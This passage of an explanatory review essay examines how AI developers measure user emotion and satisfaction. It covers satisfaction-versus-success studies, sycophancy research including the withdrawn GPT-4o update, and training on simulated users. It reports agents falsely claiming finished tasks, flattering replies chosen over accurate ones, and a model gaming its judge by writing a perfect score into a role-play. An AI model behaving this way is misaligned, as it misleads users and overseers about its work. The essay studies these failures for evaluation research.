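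Some results are more favourable. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, the wellbeing app Flourish helped students maintain positive feelings such as calm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI companions relieved loneliness for up to a week, about as well as talking to a human stranger in one comparison. In another comparison, daily texting with an AI companion helped less than texting with a randomly assigned human peer, although the human pairs had also met briefly in person. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study that followed Character.AI users, found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing.

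None of these trials varied what a system does once it infers distress. A direct test would randomly give some flagged users a question and others a hotline number, then ask them all a few days later how they were and whether they had spoken to anyone. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. People who agree may be less guarded than those who don't, but the trial would still be much better evidence than a count of compliant replies.

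### When a painful conversation helps

Without follow-up, developers have only the conversation to rely on. Anthropic studied how users' tone changed during conversations they had with Claude in 2025 about personal matters. These conversations made up 2.9 per cent of the total. A model rated users' messages from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), and the researchers compared the first three messages in each conversation with the last three. When people sought coaching, counselling, companionship or advice, their tone was typically slightly more positive at the end than at the start.

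Anthropic wrote that its analysis "captures only expressed language in single conversations, not emotional states", and didn't claim any lasting benefit. It also noted that people tend to describe a problem at the start and discuss it in more neutral words later, so the score could rise without anyone feeling better. A closing "thank you" would also raise the score. Miles McCain, one of the researchers, told Axios that the absence of clear negative spirals was reassuring (*How Claude became an emotional support bot*, 2025). That absence is reassuring about the typical conversation, but an average can't rule out spirals among a small number of users.

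The man who wants to transfer his dog's registration before he kills himself on Friday shows how badly Anthropic's measure can mislead. Suppose one assistant explains the form and he thanks it. His first three messages are neutral and his last three score 0, 0.5 and 0.5, an improvement of 0.33. Another assistant explains the form and asks whether something has happened that makes this week important. He avoids the question at first, then admits his plan, writes that he is ashamed and frightened, and eventually agrees to ring his sister while the conversation is still open. His last three messages score −0.5, −1 and −0.5, a decline of 0.67, so the measure rates this conversation much lower than the first.

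Less dramatic conversations can follow the same course. A woman who has avoided talking about her father's death for a year may be in tears by the end and sleep better for the rest of the month. But a conversation can also become more painful because the assistant is making things worse, and the transcript may look much the same. To tell the two apart, someone has to find out how the user is doing later.

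Expressed distress can also fall because people learn what happens when they express it. If a sad remark causes a switch to a stricter model or a message to a parent, some users will stop making sad remarks. The developer's figures would then improve, but more of the people in danger would write like the man with the dog.

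## User satisfaction and user benefit

People can leave a conversation pleased or annoyed with an assistant whether or not it helped them. "Satisfaction" can refer to several things that often occur together but don't have to.

Suppose a man who has quarrelled with his brother asks an assistant to cancel his flight to the brother's wedding. The assistant makes jokes about the brother while it works, and the man laughs, though he thinks an assistant should not insult his family. The assistant tells him that the flight is cancelled, and he believes it, but the airline's system has rejected the request. A week later the brothers make up, and the man still has a seat on the plane.

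| Sense of satisfaction | In this case | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoying the reply | Yes | Asking him at the time |
| Approving of the reply | No | Asking him once he has thought about it |
| Believing that the task succeeded | Yes | Asking him |
| The task having succeeded | No | The airline's records |
| Being better off later | Yes | How he is doing weeks later, compared with how he would have been otherwise |

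Some of the answers match only by luck. If the brothers hadn't made up, the user would have paid for a seat he didn't use. A user's judgement that they got what they wanted, the usual meaning of satisfaction, combines approval with a belief about success. Whether the flight was really cancelled isn't a user state, so a system couldn't learn it even by reading his mind perfectly.

### Ratings, clicks and next messages

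A thumbs-up from this man could be for the joke or for the cancellation. He would also press it before he could find out that the cancellation had failed. A five-point scale has the same problems, and people tend to give generous ratings on it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, compared ratings with comments from the same people. In 1,206 sessions, paid online workers chatted with one of six models for about ten minutes, and GPT-4o then interviewed them about it. They gave the interviewer an average rating of 4.58 out of 5. Another model scored their general comments from 1 (bad) to 3 (good), and these averaged 1.97, near the middle of the scale. Ratings and comment scores were only weakly correlated. Llama 3 received the highest ratings but the second-lowest scores for general comments.

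Liu and colleagues think the interviews come closer to what people thought. That may be right, since workers who depend on good reviews from their clients have a reason to be polite. But an interviewer who asks for improvements also invites criticism, and someone can sincerely give a tool five stars and still list its faults. The comparison does establish that the ratings and the interviews can't both be measuring the same thing well.

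Behaviour is also hard to interpret. Researchers counted frequent use as success in trials of voice assistants for older adults, but *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that some of the heaviest users were unhappy because they had been repeating requests that kept failing.

*When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) found that adding the user's next message to a classifier's input raised its accuracy at detecting satisfaction from about 75 to 95 per cent. But those users had to write feedback when a reply was bad. On data from users who didn't have to, the improvement was much smaller, from 65 to 71 on a related measure.

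Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested whether models could detect users' disappointment in 107 ChatGPT conversations where users had marked the answers that disappointed them. The researchers measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that followed a disappointing answer, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Guessing would score 17.8 per cent. GPT-5.1 scored about 26 per cent from the user's message alone, and a small model trained for the task scored 33. The small model still scored 32 per cent when it saw only the assistant's answer and not the user's reaction. One disappointed user, who had asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop, wrote "SHORTER", which could easily be an ordinary request if read without the earlier message.

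### Models that read transcripts

Developers increasingly use a language model to judge satisfaction from a whole conversation, and their instructions often mix the five senses of the word. The prompt in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) has the model consider whether the problem was solved, the user's tone, any gratitude and how the conversation ended. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counts both "thanks!" and a smooth move to the next step as satisfaction. It also treats an apology from the assistant as strong evidence that the user was dissatisfied, so the judging model's inference about the user depends partly on the assistant's inference.

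Researchers often check such labels against other readers' judgments, as *WildFeedback* (2024) did with four expert annotators. But as with emotion labels, readers may agree with one another much more than with the user. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), three annotators tried to take the user's perspective as they rated transcripts of people using an Alexa assistant for cooking and home repairs. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with one another but at only 0.24 with the users' own. They were also lower, averaging 2.7 out of 5, while users averaged 3.4.

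User satisfaction is hard to predict partly because people have different standards. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used ratings of individual replies from 90 users, many of them students, who were planning trips, meals, gifts or lessons. Scores from judges built on a small model, Qwen3-8B, correlated with these ratings at between 0.13 and 0.21 when the judges had no information about the user. The correlation rose to 0.36 when the judges were given a summary of how that user had rated earlier conversations, including what had separated a 3 from a 4. This is consistent with the failure of model judges to predict what scientists liked in a research assistant.

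Breaking the question into parts also helps. In *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024), 13 professional annotators asked an assistant about Microsoft's cloud service and then rated their own 223 conversations. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about each conversation, one on overall satisfaction and the others on matters such as naturalness, conciseness and citation quality. A small network learned from other conversations how each annotator tended to score.

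| What the prediction used | Correlation with the user's satisfaction rating |
|---|---|
| The model's direct answer about satisfaction | 0.14 |
| The direct answer, adjusted to the individual user | 0.21 |
| The model's answers to all nine questions, adjusted to the user | 0.35 |
| The same, plus the user's own answers to the other eight questions | 0.72 |

Both predictions were adjusted to the user, so the rise from 0.21 to 0.35 comes from the finer questions. The last row shows that users' satisfaction followed fairly closely from their own answers to these questions. The remaining difficulty was that GPT-3.5's answers often differed from theirs, and a current model would probably do better. An automatic estimate of how many of the assistant's sentences were factually correct predicted satisfaction poorly, at 0.22, so even a perfect predictor of these ratings wouldn't measure accuracy.

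### When judges agree and the task has failed

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) directly tested whether satisfaction can stand in for success. In its customer service simulations, one language model played a customer with a task, such as changing an order or rebooking a flight, and another played the agent. The agent made its changes in a test database, so software could check, mostly by fixed rules, whether it had done what the customer needed.

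Three people then read 150 of the conversations and rated them from 1 to 7. They saw only what the customer would have seen and were told to rate the feeling of being served, not the mechanics. They agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79). Satisfaction ratings from two model judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, correlated with the panel's at 0.846 and 0.827, about as high as the agreement between the human raters. This is an excellent result by the usual standard for model judges.

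The panel was satisfied, with an average rating of at least 5, in 40 conversations.

| | Task failed | Task succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel satisfied | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Panel not satisfied | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

The panel's satisfaction therefore gave no information about whether the task had succeeded. In one conversation, a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed. The agent got 12 of 13 steps right, missed an order and said it had completed everything. The panel gave it 5.5 and a model judge gave it 7.

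The panel and the models were presumably responding to the same things, such as a friendly tone and a confident statement that the work was done. Their agreement is good evidence that the models can measure how pleasant the service seems to a reader. It can't show that the models measure success, because the panel's own ratings didn't track success. Given a correlation of 0.846 between a model judge and the panel, and of −0.147 between the panel and success, the judge's correlation with success could be anything from −0.65 to 0.40, and the only way to find it is to compare the judge's ratings with the outcomes.

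The figure of 57.5 per cent comes from only 40 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 72 per cent. However, the correlation across all 150 conversations was slightly negative, which makes a strong positive link unlikely. The conversations were also unusual because they came from 12 versions of one model, four of which Bodhwani and colleagues had deliberately impaired. One of those four stopped after six steps and never completed a task, yet the panel gave it an average rating of 4.6, perhaps because its conversations ended while they were still going well.

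In a larger set of about 3,700 conversations with 25 agents, satisfaction gave some information about success. Of the conversations that a model rated as satisfying from the visible text alone, 32.7 per cent failed, compared with 40.2 per cent of all conversations. Another judge saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the database, and was told to prioritise company policy and resolving the task. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0 per cent had failed. When two agents' success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, the better agent had the higher average satisfaction about 90 per cent of the time. For closer pairs, the worse agent had the higher average 30 per cent of the time. A company could therefore use average satisfaction to tell a good agent from a much worse one, but could not use satisfaction to decide whether a particular customer achieved their goal.

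The panel members were observers reading about customers who didn't exist. A real traveller might ask for a confirmation number, or change their rating after the airline charged them. *GAUGE* therefore doesn't show that real customers' satisfaction is unrelated to success. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) compared voice assistants and found a correlation of 0.87 between the share of task steps completed and users' overall satisfaction. The exceptions were modest. For example, users preferred a system that completed 61 per cent of steps to one that completed 64 per cent.

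Satisfaction may follow success more closely when users can see whether the result is right. People who need a tutor often can't easily spot the tutor's mistakes. In a set of maths lessons that Bodhwani and colleagues also examined, people rated 31 conversations at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of those ended in a wrong answer. In one lesson that got full marks, the tutor explained that each of 11 players makes 30 passes, then gave the total as 165 instead of 330.

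An assistant can also complete a task and still give the user good reason to disapprove. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) looked at 4,594 conversations in which an assistant had completed a simulated user's task. In 43.8 per cent of them, the assistant had left at least one of the user's needs partly or wholly unmet, often by ignoring how the user had asked for help.

### Support that feels helpful

Emotional support can't be checked against a database, so researchers have compared ordinary readers with experts. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The researchers distinguished soothing the writer, reframing the situation and endorsing the writer's view of who or what was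 to blame. Both roles made the replies more soothing. Compared with the default replies, those written as a friend endorsed more and reframed less, while those written as a therapist endorsed less and reframed more.

Ninety-four American adults then rated replies to 30 of the posts. They found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. About three people also checked each reply for specific behaviours. By majority vote, they noticed 18 (60 per cent) of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both identified.

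So a favourable rating doesn't show whether a reply took the writer's side. The equal ratings are weaker evidence that readers can't tell good support from bad. The friend and the therapist differed in endorsement by only about 0.3 standard deviations, too little to have much effect on a rating of the whole reply. The experts agreed only moderately about endorsement (a kappa of 0.40). Endorsement also isn't always a mistake, since some people who say their boss treated them unfairly are right.

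Despite the title, the raters were not users but people reading about strangers' troubles. A person in the middle of a quarrel might value an ally much more than they did, as users' preference for sycophantic replies suggests. The study didn't follow the people who wrote the posts, so it can't show which replies would have left them better off.

### The user's own verdict

A good argument against this checking is that satisfaction is the user's own judgment of a service meant for them, so an expert who overrules it is substituting their own taste. Liu and colleagues write that the "ultimate verdict" on a model is how it serves its users. If a woman wants a friend's sympathy after a bad day, she isn't wrong to want it just because a counsellor would prefer to help her reframe what happened.

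The argument works for enjoyment. The user may misreport what she felt, but nobody else is in a better position to know. It also works for approval, although people can approve of something because they have been misled. The T-shirt customer's approval was real, but he would probably have withdrawn it on seeing his orders. A developer who relies on approval should therefore want to know whether customers still approve once they know the facts, and can ask the customer again after the parcel arrives.

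Users also know what they believe about a task, but they have no special authority over whether the belief is true. They decide what would count as success, and the man with the flight could have decided that a refund mattered more than a cancellation. Once he has chosen a goal, the airline's records are better evidence of whether he achieved it than his opinion is. Correcting him about the outcome doesn't overrule his values, and he would presumably want to be told.

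Whether users are better off later is the hardest case, and the argument only partly holds there. People have a large say in what makes their own lives go well, and an expert's dislike of a reply doesn't show that it did harm. But users can't foresee the effects of a conversation, and even afterwards they may not know which changes it caused. Finding out whether it helped them takes both a controlled trial and their own accounts of how they are.

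The argument also supports deferring only to the user, not to three people reading a simulated conversation or a language model estimating what a customer would have felt. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) had models choose which of two booking assistants a simulated customer would prefer. The models favoured assistants that adapted to the customer's personality, although these were slightly less truthful. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues accurately call the measure "an observer judgment of presumed satisfaction". A company that uses such a score to choose between assistants, or as a reward in training, hasn't asked a customer, so it can't defend the score by saying that the customer knows best.

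## Sycophancy and the user's apparent feelings

A user's approval can mislead a developer. Suppose a woman shows an assistant her plan for a café and mentions she has been miserable since her divorce. The plan leaves out the rent, and with rent included the café would lose £900 a month. An assistant that calls the plan wonderful is being sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with, flatters or validates a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

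Inferences about users can make a model sycophantic in two ways. During training, the developer may take users' thumbs-up for praise as a sign that the praise helped them, which teaches the model to praise. During a conversation, the model may infer from a word like "miserable" that the user is upset, and leave out a criticism it would have given to someone who sounded cheerful.

### The GPT-4o update

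The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 is a well-documented case of the training route. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Friday 25 April. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

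The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI didn't say how much each change contributed.

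A signal doesn't have to dominate the reward to have this effect. Suppose a developer scores each reply out of 10 for quality and for approval, and combines the scores with a weight w:

R = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

A frank reply about the café scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. When w, the weight on approval, is 0.2, the frank reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. When w is 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, although quality still has more weight than approval.

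Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. None of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. The user trial was badly suited to catching it, because OpenAI's trials compare models partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses, which the new reward also used. If training had led users to approve of responses that didn't benefit them, the trial would have shown only that approval was high.

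OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. In its first statement, it had also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This weighting should help in cases like the café, where the user would soon discover the mistake when paying the rent, but it should help less when users never find out that the advice was bad.

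### What people approve of

Someone who takes bad advice about a quarrel may never learn that it was bad. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, on average. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, since the figures for the three sets of messages were 48, 51 and 47. The 51 comes from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by design. For the general advice questions, the rate covers only replies that clearly took a side, and a typical model took one in 885 of 3,027 cases.

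They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. About two-thirds imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The other 800 discussed a quarrel of their own with a model over eight turns. In these chats, people who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality.

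The only alternative to the sycophantic model was one that disapproved of what the participant had done, so the disapproval may account for part of the difference. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the real quarrels, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Fault is clearer in the imagined disputes, because Reddit users had judged the person in the participant's position to be in the wrong. The sycophantic reply still got the higher rating. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward replies that left people less willing to apologise.

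Existing training data favour agreement less than one might expect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between replies. People chose the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference for validation was often strongest where the user was right.

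The exceptions depended on who was choosing between the replies. When users made moral claims that a grading model judged to be invalid, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points. In a collection built to represent diverse values, annotators from five countries slightly favoured the less validating one. So whom a developer asks, and how, may matter as much as any general human taste for flattery. Even a weak preference could have a large effect if training strengthens it, as in the café calculation.

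Training can also produce sycophancy when users' approval plays no part in it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking schemes for various values, and its scheme for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with schemes that either promoted or discouraged each of 20 values. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests after training that promoted the values and 36.9 per cent after training that discouraged them. They had chosen these values because they expected them to cause sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had no consistent effect, so the result shows that such training can cause sycophancy but not how often it does.

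### A sentence about sadness

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the clearest experiment on the conversational route, reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping the content. They then trained five models on these rewritten conversations and asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers, on subjects such as medicine and conspiracy theories. They added a sentence expressing the user's feelings, a false belief, or both to some questions.

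| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.24 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, an emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

The last figure comes from a separate analysis, in which the gap for the question alone was 6.8 points. Anger and happiness didn't significantly change the gap, so the models weren't simply reacting to emotional language. Emotion seems to have added little once the user had stated a false belief.

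As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, which suggests that warmth, not the extra training, made the warm models less reliable. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. When they trained three smaller models on a larger set of similar conversations without changing the tone, reliability often fell as much as it did with warm replies. Both results may be right, since any extra training may reduce reliability more in small models.

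To represent sadness in these tests, the researchers wrote sentences such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" and attached them to questions at random, so no sad people were involved. This design is good for showing that a sign of feeling can change a factual answer, because the questions were otherwise identical. But it doesn't show how models treat people who really are sad, many of whom would ask the question without mentioning their mood.

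The effect doesn't always go in the same direction. When Shi and colleagues also added emotional sentences to questions, all six model versions they tested became more honest on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, but medical reasoning got worse in five of them. The accuracy of one unmodified model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 43 to 29 per cent, partly because it sometimes answered a medical question by referring the user to crisis support.

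Sycophancy affects a model's opinions about a user's conduct more easily than its statements of fact. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same Reddit posts in two ways, as a story about someone else and as a message from the user. In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. When the story was about someone else, one model called this highly unethical. When the juror was the user, it wrote that jurors should be impartial. When the instructions added that the user had been feeling sad lately, it wrote that some satisfaction was understandable.

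Depending on the model, 28 to 46 per cent of the critical verdicts disappeared when the user presented the story as their own. The wording of the prompts may explain part of that drop, because the researchers asked for a comment on the narrator's behaviour only in the first version. The comparison between moods avoids this problem because the messages were otherwise the same. Mentioning loneliness raised the share of withheld criticism by a further 12.9 percentage points on average, and mentioning distress raised it by 10.3. Mentioning joy raised it by 7.8, so a large part of the effect may come from any mention of the user's feelings. When an unhappy user expressed an unpopular opinion, the models tended to avoid taking a position and seldom switched to full agreement.

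### Tact

People soften criticism for a miserable friend too, and most would think less of someone who didn't. An assistant that ignored the woman's divorce would be a poor adviser in some ways. But how it delivers a criticism is separate from whether it gives one.

| | Mentions the loss | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | "You've put real care into this after a hard year. Once the rent is in, though, it loses £900 a month." | "You've put real care into this after a hard year, and you deserve it." |
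| Blunt | "You forgot the rent. It loses £900 a month." | "Looks fine." |

Both replies in the first column give her the information she needs, and the gentle one is probably better. The replies in the second column are both sycophantic, even the one without warmth.

Some tests of sycophancy confuse acknowledging a user's view with agreeing with it. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took comments telling Reddit users that they were in the wrong and had a model reword them to acknowledge the other person's view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, yet the reworded comments scored much higher on four common measures of sycophancy combined. In Messick's terms, the scores are affected by something outside the construct. When 200 people compared original and reworded replies on a seven-point scale, they rated the reworded versions 1.5 points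 higher for comments written by humans, but only 0.13 points higher for replies written by models.

This objection doesn't invalidate the other findings. Ibrahim and colleagues counted wrong answers, and Li and colleagues judged the position a reply took separately from its tone. Evaluators can also build tests that hold tone constant. *FIGS* (2026) used 50 pairs of equally warm replies in which one reached the conclusion the evidence supported and the other simply agreed with the user. A model acting as judge told them apart in 48 pairs. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone and content independently. They found that whether a reply took participants' side affected how far they thought themselves in the right, but whether its style was warm or neutral made no significant difference.

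Leaving something out is the hardest case. A friend might reasonably wait a week before mentioning the rent, but an assistant may not get another chance, since the woman could sign the lease tomorrow.

### Newer models, memory and profiles

Developers can reduce sycophancy by training against it directly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of real conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The rate was 25 per cent in conversations about relationships and 38 per cent in those about spirituality. It was 18 per cent when the user pushed back, compared with 9 per cent when they didn't.

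Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations containing that kind of pressure and used them in training. In a test where models continued real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The two models differ in other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole improvement. The grader, another Claude model, could judge only whether a reply sounded too agreeable, because nobody knew whether the absent partner was at fault.

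Memory could work against this progress, because it gives a model more signs to react to. In 2025 OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later tests did find a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a description of an invented user, followed by a message written for that user which invited undue agreement. The description raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the description from the message. A description of a different user made little difference.

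*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a less personal mechanism. Of the questions on which a profile led to sycophancy, 58 per cent did so with at least three-quarters of the profiles, and under 6 per cent depended on a particular kind of user. The two results don't fit together neatly, perhaps because the first study tailored its questions to its users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) generally found more agreement when models had a memory profile, but not with Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

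A stored mood also goes out of date. If a note that the woman is miserable stays in the assistant's memory, the assistant may still be softening its verdicts on her business a year after she has recovered.

### Would better emotion reading help?

When a model flatters users in its factual answers in conversation, the cause isn't that it misreads their feelings, and knowing how they really felt wouldn't make it stop. The correct answer doesn't depend on those feelings. A model can work out whether a café is losing money, for example, without knowing the owner's mood.

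Better detection of sadness could increase the number of errors. Suppose a model gets 20 per cent of answers wrong normally and 25 per cent wrong when it detects sadness. Among 1,000 sad users, a detector that identifies half of them leads to 225 wrong answers, and a perfect detector leads to 250. The better detector would help only users who weren't sad but whom the old one had classified as sad. The remedy is to stop signs of sadness from affecting whether the answer is right. A developer can test for this effect without knowing how anyone feels, by changing the sentence about mood in a prompt and checking whether the facts and the verdict in the answer stay the same.

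In some cases, though, the user's state is part of the question. Whether the woman should sign a ten-year lease this month may well depend on how she is coping, and an assistant that misjudged this could advise her badly. An accurate reading would also help the assistant decide how to deliver the advice, since some people find sympathy from software irritating.

Inferring users' feelings more accurately would remove some errors in training, such as counting sarcastic or merely polite thanks as success. But people who enjoy flattery really are pleased by it, as were the participants who preferred the sycophantic replies. Training on a perfect measure of their pleasure would still reward those replies, because a reply can please people without benefiting them.

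The best evidence for the opposite view concerns intent more than emotion. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their assumptions about what users wanted. For messages about personal conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. The researchers then found patterns in two Llama models' internal activity that corresponded to these assumptions. Weakening the patterns for wanting validation or emotional support made the replies less validating, with little loss of general quality, but had only small and inconsistent effects on agreement with factual errors. *Social Priors* (2026) later found a weaker link between a model's stated assumptions and how validating its replies were, with a correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.62 in the earlier study.

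The models' assumptions also seem to be partly wrong. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues showed people Reddit posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly. Asked what the writer wanted from other people, participants answered reassurance or emotional support 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 54 per cent when they imagined putting the same question to an AI system. A model that learned from conversations between people might therefore overestimate how much comfort its users expect.

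Correcting that estimate would make some replies franker. But 54 per cent is still a majority, and the participants were imagining a question rather than asking about a quarrel of their own. Even if the woman with the café did want reassurance, and the model correctly inferred this, it would still have to tell her about the rent.

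## Training on inferred emotion and satisfaction

A satisfaction score that is good enough to compare two versions of an assistant can still be a bad training target, because training changes what the assistant writes.

Suppose that a score consists of the user's real satisfaction plus an unrelated error, and that it correlates with satisfaction at 0.8 across ordinary replies. If satisfaction and error are both normally distributed and a developer picks the highest-scoring of these replies, then on average 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the gain in score is a gain in satisfaction. But training can also make a kind of reply common because it scores well, even if it was previously too rare to affect the correlation, such as a cheerful goodbye in the middle of a conversation. The 0.8 correlation then no longer applies.

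### Three ways for a reward to rise

Training on satisfaction involves the user's state, a sign of that state, and something that turns the sign into a number, usually a reward model. The measured reward can rise because the state improved, because the sign changed without the state, or because the reward model misread the sign. If all three are on the same scale, the gain splits exactly:

gain in reward = gain in state + gain in (sign − state) + gain in (reward − sign)

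In the earlier spreadsheet example, suppose the state, the sign and the reward all have an invented score of 2 out of 10 after the third failed answer. The sign is how satisfied the user's next message would seem to a careful reader.

| Next reply | State | Sign | Reward | How the gain in reward splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right setting, briefly explained | 8 | 6 | 6 | State +6, sign −2, misreading 0 |
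| A charming apology without a fix | 3 | 8 | 8 | State +1, sign +5, misreading 0 |
| "Glad that's sorted! Bye for now!" | 2 | 3 | 9 | State 0, sign +1, misreading +6 |

If the assistant gives the right setting, the user writes "ok, works" and goes back to the stock list. If it apologizes, the user replies with friendly thanks. If it says goodbye, the user replies with a curt "ok bye". Training selects the goodbye because the reward model has learned to associate that reply with happy endings. If the developer corrects this error, training selects the apology. No further improvement in interpreting the user's messages would make training select the right setting, because the user's words really are warmer after the apology.

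*OdysSim* (2026) describes a judging model that misread a social role-play during training. The model being trained raised its marks by writing into the dialogue that its relationship score should be perfect. The developers added a detector and a penalty, and the detected rate of this behaviour fell from 20–25 per cent to nearly zero. The same detector apparently set the penalty and measured the rate, so the model could also have learned tricks that the detector missed.

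### A language model as the user

Learning from real users is slow and expensive, and a half-trained model may hurt them. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) uses a language model to play the user instead. Each simulated user has a personality, a troubling event to talk about and a hidden wish, such as to be heard.

After each of the assistant's replies, the simulator infers what the reply was meant to convey, whether it fits the hidden wish, and what the character would think and feel about it. It then adjusts the character's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points in either direction, and writes the character's next message in a matching mood. The conversation ends when the score reaches 0 or 100, or after a set number of turns. The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100.

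Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 such scenarios and tested it on 100 others. The best version, which wrote out its thoughts before each reply, raised the average final score from 13.3 to 79.2, close to GPT-4o's 79.9. A version that replied directly reached 61.7. In the best version, the share of conversations that ended with the highest possible score rose from 2 to 42 per cent, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent. That version also kept most of its other abilities, with a maths score of 76.6 compared with 77.8 before training.

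The test used the same kind of simulator that had supplied the reward. Wang and colleagues also built a stricter simulator, in which the simulated user hid its wish more carefully and gave little credit for general encouragement. On a fixed set of replies, the user's mood improved 52 per cent of the time with the ordinary simulator and 33 per cent with the stricter one. The best model's score dropped to 59.6 with the stricter simulator. A stricter test is harder for any model, so the drop doesn't prove that this one had learned the quirks of the ordinary simulator. But how empathetic a model appears clearly depends on which simulated user a developer chooses.

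### What "verifiable" means here

The "V" in RLVER stands for "verifiable". When a model is trained on mathematics, a reward is verifiable if a program can compare the model's answer with a known correct one. Wang and colleagues use the word because the simulator follows fixed steps to derive each change in emotion from the character's personality, the character's aims and the conversation so far. Anyone can read those steps and check whether they make sense.

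Nobody feels the emotion being scored, so nobody can check whether the final score is true. The character's description can establish that some replies are wrong, such as a list of advice for a character who wants someone to listen. But we can't infer from it whether that character would end the conversation with a score of 70 or 40.

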